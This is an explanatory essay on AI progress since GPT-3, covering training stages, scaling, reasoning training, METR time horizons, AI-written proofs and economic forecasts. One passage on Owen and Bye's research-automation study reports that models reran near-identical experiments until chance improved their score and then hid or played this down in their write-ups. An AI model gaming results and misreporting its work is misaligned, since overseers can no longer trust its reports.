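The clearest evidence of stages comes from training, and much of it concerns in-context learning, the ability that made GPT-3 stand out. Transformers have units called attention heads, which draw on different parts of the earlier text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it, so after A B C A B it predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Olsson and colleagues in which these heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When Olsson and colleagues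 changed the architecture so that these heads could form more easily, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never developed. The heads therefore appear to cause the improvement, at least in small models.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages without choosing an ability in advance. At intervals during training, they estimated the local learning coefficient of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. This coefficient measures how many small changes to the parameters leave the loss almost the same. It is the exponent *λ* in the rule that, as *ε* shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within *ε* of a minimum shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ*, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With a single parameter *w*, a loss of *w*² gives *λ* = 1/2, and the flatter *w*⁴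 gives 1/4. A lower value means a flatter region and, in this sense, a simpler model.

Hoogland and colleagues treated plateaus in this coefficient as the boundaries between stages, and then checked what the model had learned in each one.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens; starts to use word position |
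| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues also found five stages in a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that they trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples. In its second stage, the model learned to use the examples. In the third and fourth, it got worse at handling unusually large inputs, so a later stage is not always an improvement. Training with other random seeds produced similar divisions, but they do not claim that the stages are universal. They leave open whether changes in the coefficient cause changes in ability, despite the word "drives" in their title.

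The order in which Hoogland and colleagues' language model learned resembled the order Olsson and colleagues had found across finished models of increasing depth. The shallowest of those finished models used only the current token, and deeper ones used more of the context. This resemblance makes it plausible that some steps in training have counterparts across model sizes. But GPT-3 has about 58,000 times as many parameters as Hoogland's model, and the later skills in orthonormal's claim are far more complicated than copying a pattern.

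Later researchers have refined the method to follow individual attention heads, though so far only in toy models. Barez and colleagues say that the evidence for stages from the local learning coefficient is still largely retrospective, because researchers match changes in the coefficient to known events after training, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition.

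## Whether larger models were enough

### GPT-6 by name and by size

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and GPT-6 was out by October 2026. It stopped publishing parameter counts with GPT-4, so outsiders compare the models by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A transformer needs about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For GPT-3, that gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, 60 to 70 times as many. GPT-5's training run was much larger still, but progress in 2025 involved no very large jumps, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

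The GPT-6 that forecasters discussed in 2020 would have been far larger. Even at the low-end estimate of 1.75 × 10¹⁷ parameters, it would have needed 175 million A100 chips running for 100 days, if the slower forecaster's chip estimate is scaled up in proportion to model size. At 400 watts each, those chips would draw 70 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion. Even if newer chips did the same work with a fifth of the power, the campuses would cost about $570 billion, more than the roughly $400 billion that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested in 2025 for all purposes.

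Nobody was trying to build such a model, because in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla had changed how labs trained language models. Chinchilla beat models several times its size by training on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. At that ratio, the GPT-6 imagined in 2020 would need 3.5 × 10¹⁸ tokens, 350,000 times the ten trillion that Jones had budgeted for a model a thousand times larger than GPT-3. Gwern concluded within months that parameter counts would stop growing, and that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM would remain the largest dense transformer, a type of model that uses all its parameters on every token.

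So the model called GPT-6 can't show whether a network a million times larger than GPT-3 would transform the economy. It is a better test of the looser claim that developers could keep improving the same kind of system until it did.

### What developers added to pretraining

GPT-3 was trained only to continue text. Its successors start with the same training but get further training after that, and they also work differently in use.

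The first addition was human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), so a two-point lead gives A a probability of about 88%. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its original behaviour. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Much of that gain came from getting the model to attempt the task the user had in mind, which nostalgebraist had seen was a problem with prompts.

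In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. This method rewards the model for being right, whereas pretraining rewards it for matching what somebody wrote, mistakes included. In terms of nostalgebraist's comparison with a mouse, adding this reward is like putting food at the end of the maze.

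Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent example. The extra text lets a model catch a mistake and start again, which GPT-3 rarely did. By Janus's arithmetic, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. If it also catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99.9% and its chance of completing the task rises to 90%.

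Finally, developers connected the models to tools. A surrounding program lets the model run code, read any error messages and try again, or search for information it lacks.

Whether any of this was a cognitive breakthrough depends partly on definition, but there is evidence on both sides. One reason to see these changes as refinements is that the underlying network is still a large pretrained transformer. Gwern also listed "inner-monologue techniques" among the promising tricks of 2022, two years before o1, so the idea of reasoning in text was known before models were properly trained to do it. Reinforcement learning is decades older than GPT. According to notes Gwern added later, designs that drop attention altogether have remained distinctly inferior and nobody uses them in practice. This counts against the medical-imaging researcher's forecast in early 2022 that a completely different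 architecture would soon take over.

However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of ability at about the time the new training produced the first reasoning models in 2024. If size had been the only thing missing, a change in training would not have mattered so much. But Epoch AI's measures lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers.

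The refinement view seems stronger. Developers' additions took a lot of engineering, but they drew on methods that researchers already knew in 2020, and the new training depends on what the model has already learned in pretraining. No one has properly tested a stricter reading of orthonormal's claim, that next-word prediction alone is enough, because developers found cheaper ways to improve their models.

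### Longer tasks

The most widely used measure of progress since GPT-3 is the time horizon, from the evaluation organization METR. Testers give software tasks to skilled people and record how long they take, then give the same tasks to a model. The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. If *h* is that horizon, the fitted curve for a task of length *t* has the form

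P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | about 6 hours |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and most of the others appear in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They credited the gains mainly to greater reliability and recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in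 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. That change raises the horizon's yearly growth from a little over threefold to about tenfold.

However, the same proportional gain in time horizon is not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, for the AIs, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. A small improvement in a model can therefore carry it across that whole range. Most of the tenfold gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls within this range, so the table probably exaggerates what the first reasoning models added. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again, so the later gains are harder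 to attribute to this effect.

The trend is also more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons also depend heavily on the success rate. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and only about an hour at 80%. METR then corrected its method, which lowered the 50% figure to around 12 hours.

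Even forecasters who follow this work closely have had trouble predicting its progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, which Cotra found much too conservative by March. November's 27 hours is close to the original guess, although the tasks had changed in between.

### Proofs, research and ordinary work

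The sceptics of 2021 and 2022 were most wrong about mathematics. Nostalgebraist had expected abstract reasoning to stay weak and lead to little. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month, show that no method using polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. The next day OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n*^2.25, where many researchers had expected an exponent of 2.

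It is hard to call this banal, or to describe a proof that contradicts what experts expected as interpolation between things they had written. But nostalgebraist's diagnosis has aged better than the forecast. Training on long reasoning supplied the self-criticism that GPT-3 had lacked, and the results in mathematics followed. However, nostalgebraist misjudged how hard that self-criticism would be to add. In 2022, Gwern guessed that automated theorem proving might soon improve suddenly, because models were getting better at code and at reasoning in text.

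Proofs suit these methods unusually well because a computer can check them. The pendulum example from the interpolation argument instead requires finding a rule in messy observations, and research with no automatic check is still difficult for the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it. On a generous count, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that and for work outside the rules reduced the figure to 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that brought no improvement.

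Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid or played down this. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it evidently remembered the human method from its training data and rebuilt part of it. It still fell short of the original result, so carrying out an idea was a problem as well as coming up with one. This is a single task, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve at it quickly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two other case studies.

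METR's staff found the same unevenness. They asked models to design new tests of AI ability and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models have nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

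Ordinary office work is less well defined than METR's software tasks, which come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons measured on work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too long. Naam criticizes the extrapolations, not METR's measurements, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's job. Still, a gap that large matters a great deal to anyone inferring economic effects from the chart.

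### The size of the impact

Orthonormal's standard was an impact the size of the Industrial Revolution's, and little has happened yet by that measure. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate how the American economy would look without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to American output. The buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

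One of the 2020 forecasters took transformative AI to mean a permanent three- to tenfold rise in the growth rate. For an economy growing at 2% a year, even a threefold rise would add four percentage points every year. Furman's 0.6% built up over a little more than two years, so it adds roughly a quarter of a point a year, about a fifteenth of that. It is also the wrong kind of growth, because it comes from spending and rising wealth and would mostly reverse if the boom ended. The Industrial Revolution made workers more productive, and Furman calls the signs that AI is doing the same "debatable and not large".

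Federal Reserve economists came to much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found small effects on jobs and productivity so far, and traced the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes older than generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists also think most of the transition probably lies ahead, and they count OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the signs that AI is already speeding up research.

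In defence of orthonormal's claim, the definition asks only for an AI *capable* of such an impact. Companies took decades to reorganize around earlier technologies, and GPT-6 had been available for a few months at most when these economists wrote. This is a fair defence of the models' potential, but they would still have to be able to do most of the work if firms let them. Hong's and Naam's results suggest that in late 2026 they could not do it dependably.

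### Forecasts that have come due

Several of the predictions from 2020 now have an answer.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google offers a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 | 2020 | No; PaLM, in 2022, was three times larger |
| GPT-6 arrives and is transformative | 2022 | No; GPT-6 arrived in 2026 without a surge in growth |
| Call centres are fully automated and cars drive themselves everywhere | 2023 | No |
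| A 100-trillion-parameter model writes new proofs | 2024 | The proofs came about two years late, without a known model of that size |
| Companies build data centres costing $1 billion to $10 billion | 2025–2026 | Yes, and larger ones |
| Nvidia is worth more than $5 trillion | 2025–2026 | Yes, in October 2025 |
| World growth starts rising towards 5–10% a year | 2025–2026 | No |

The faster forecaster gave transformative AI a 90% chance by 2025 and was plainly wrong, even allowing for the assumptions built into the question. The slower one gave it a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2030. The absence of transformative AI so far hardly counts against the first figure, and it is too early to judge the second. The slower forecaster's most accurate predictions were about investment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs $8.2 billion, and expects the American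 buildout to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took. Investment has reached the scale of an industrial revolution well before any comparable output.

Gwern's forecasts of 2022 included a prediction that large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly. Gwern later called this "the most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT, which Gwern describes as a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page, became popular so quickly that rival companies had to let the public use their models too.

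Current timelines differ mainly over how far progress on checkable tasks will extend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* cites the faster trend as support for a median of three years to AGI, but expects the trend to slow in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training budgets. When it accounts for 1% of a budget, a developer can increase spending on it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, the same increase makes the total more than five times as large.

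Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he announced that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. In a debate with Patel's other guests later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

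Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on ability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, they expect rapid improvement to continue but argue that how quickly people and organizations change will determine when its effects arrive. The participant who brought up driverless cars in 2020 had made a similar point. The economic figures so far fit this explanation well, but they fit equally well with the models not being reliable enough yet. A few more years of wider use should help to separate the two explanations.
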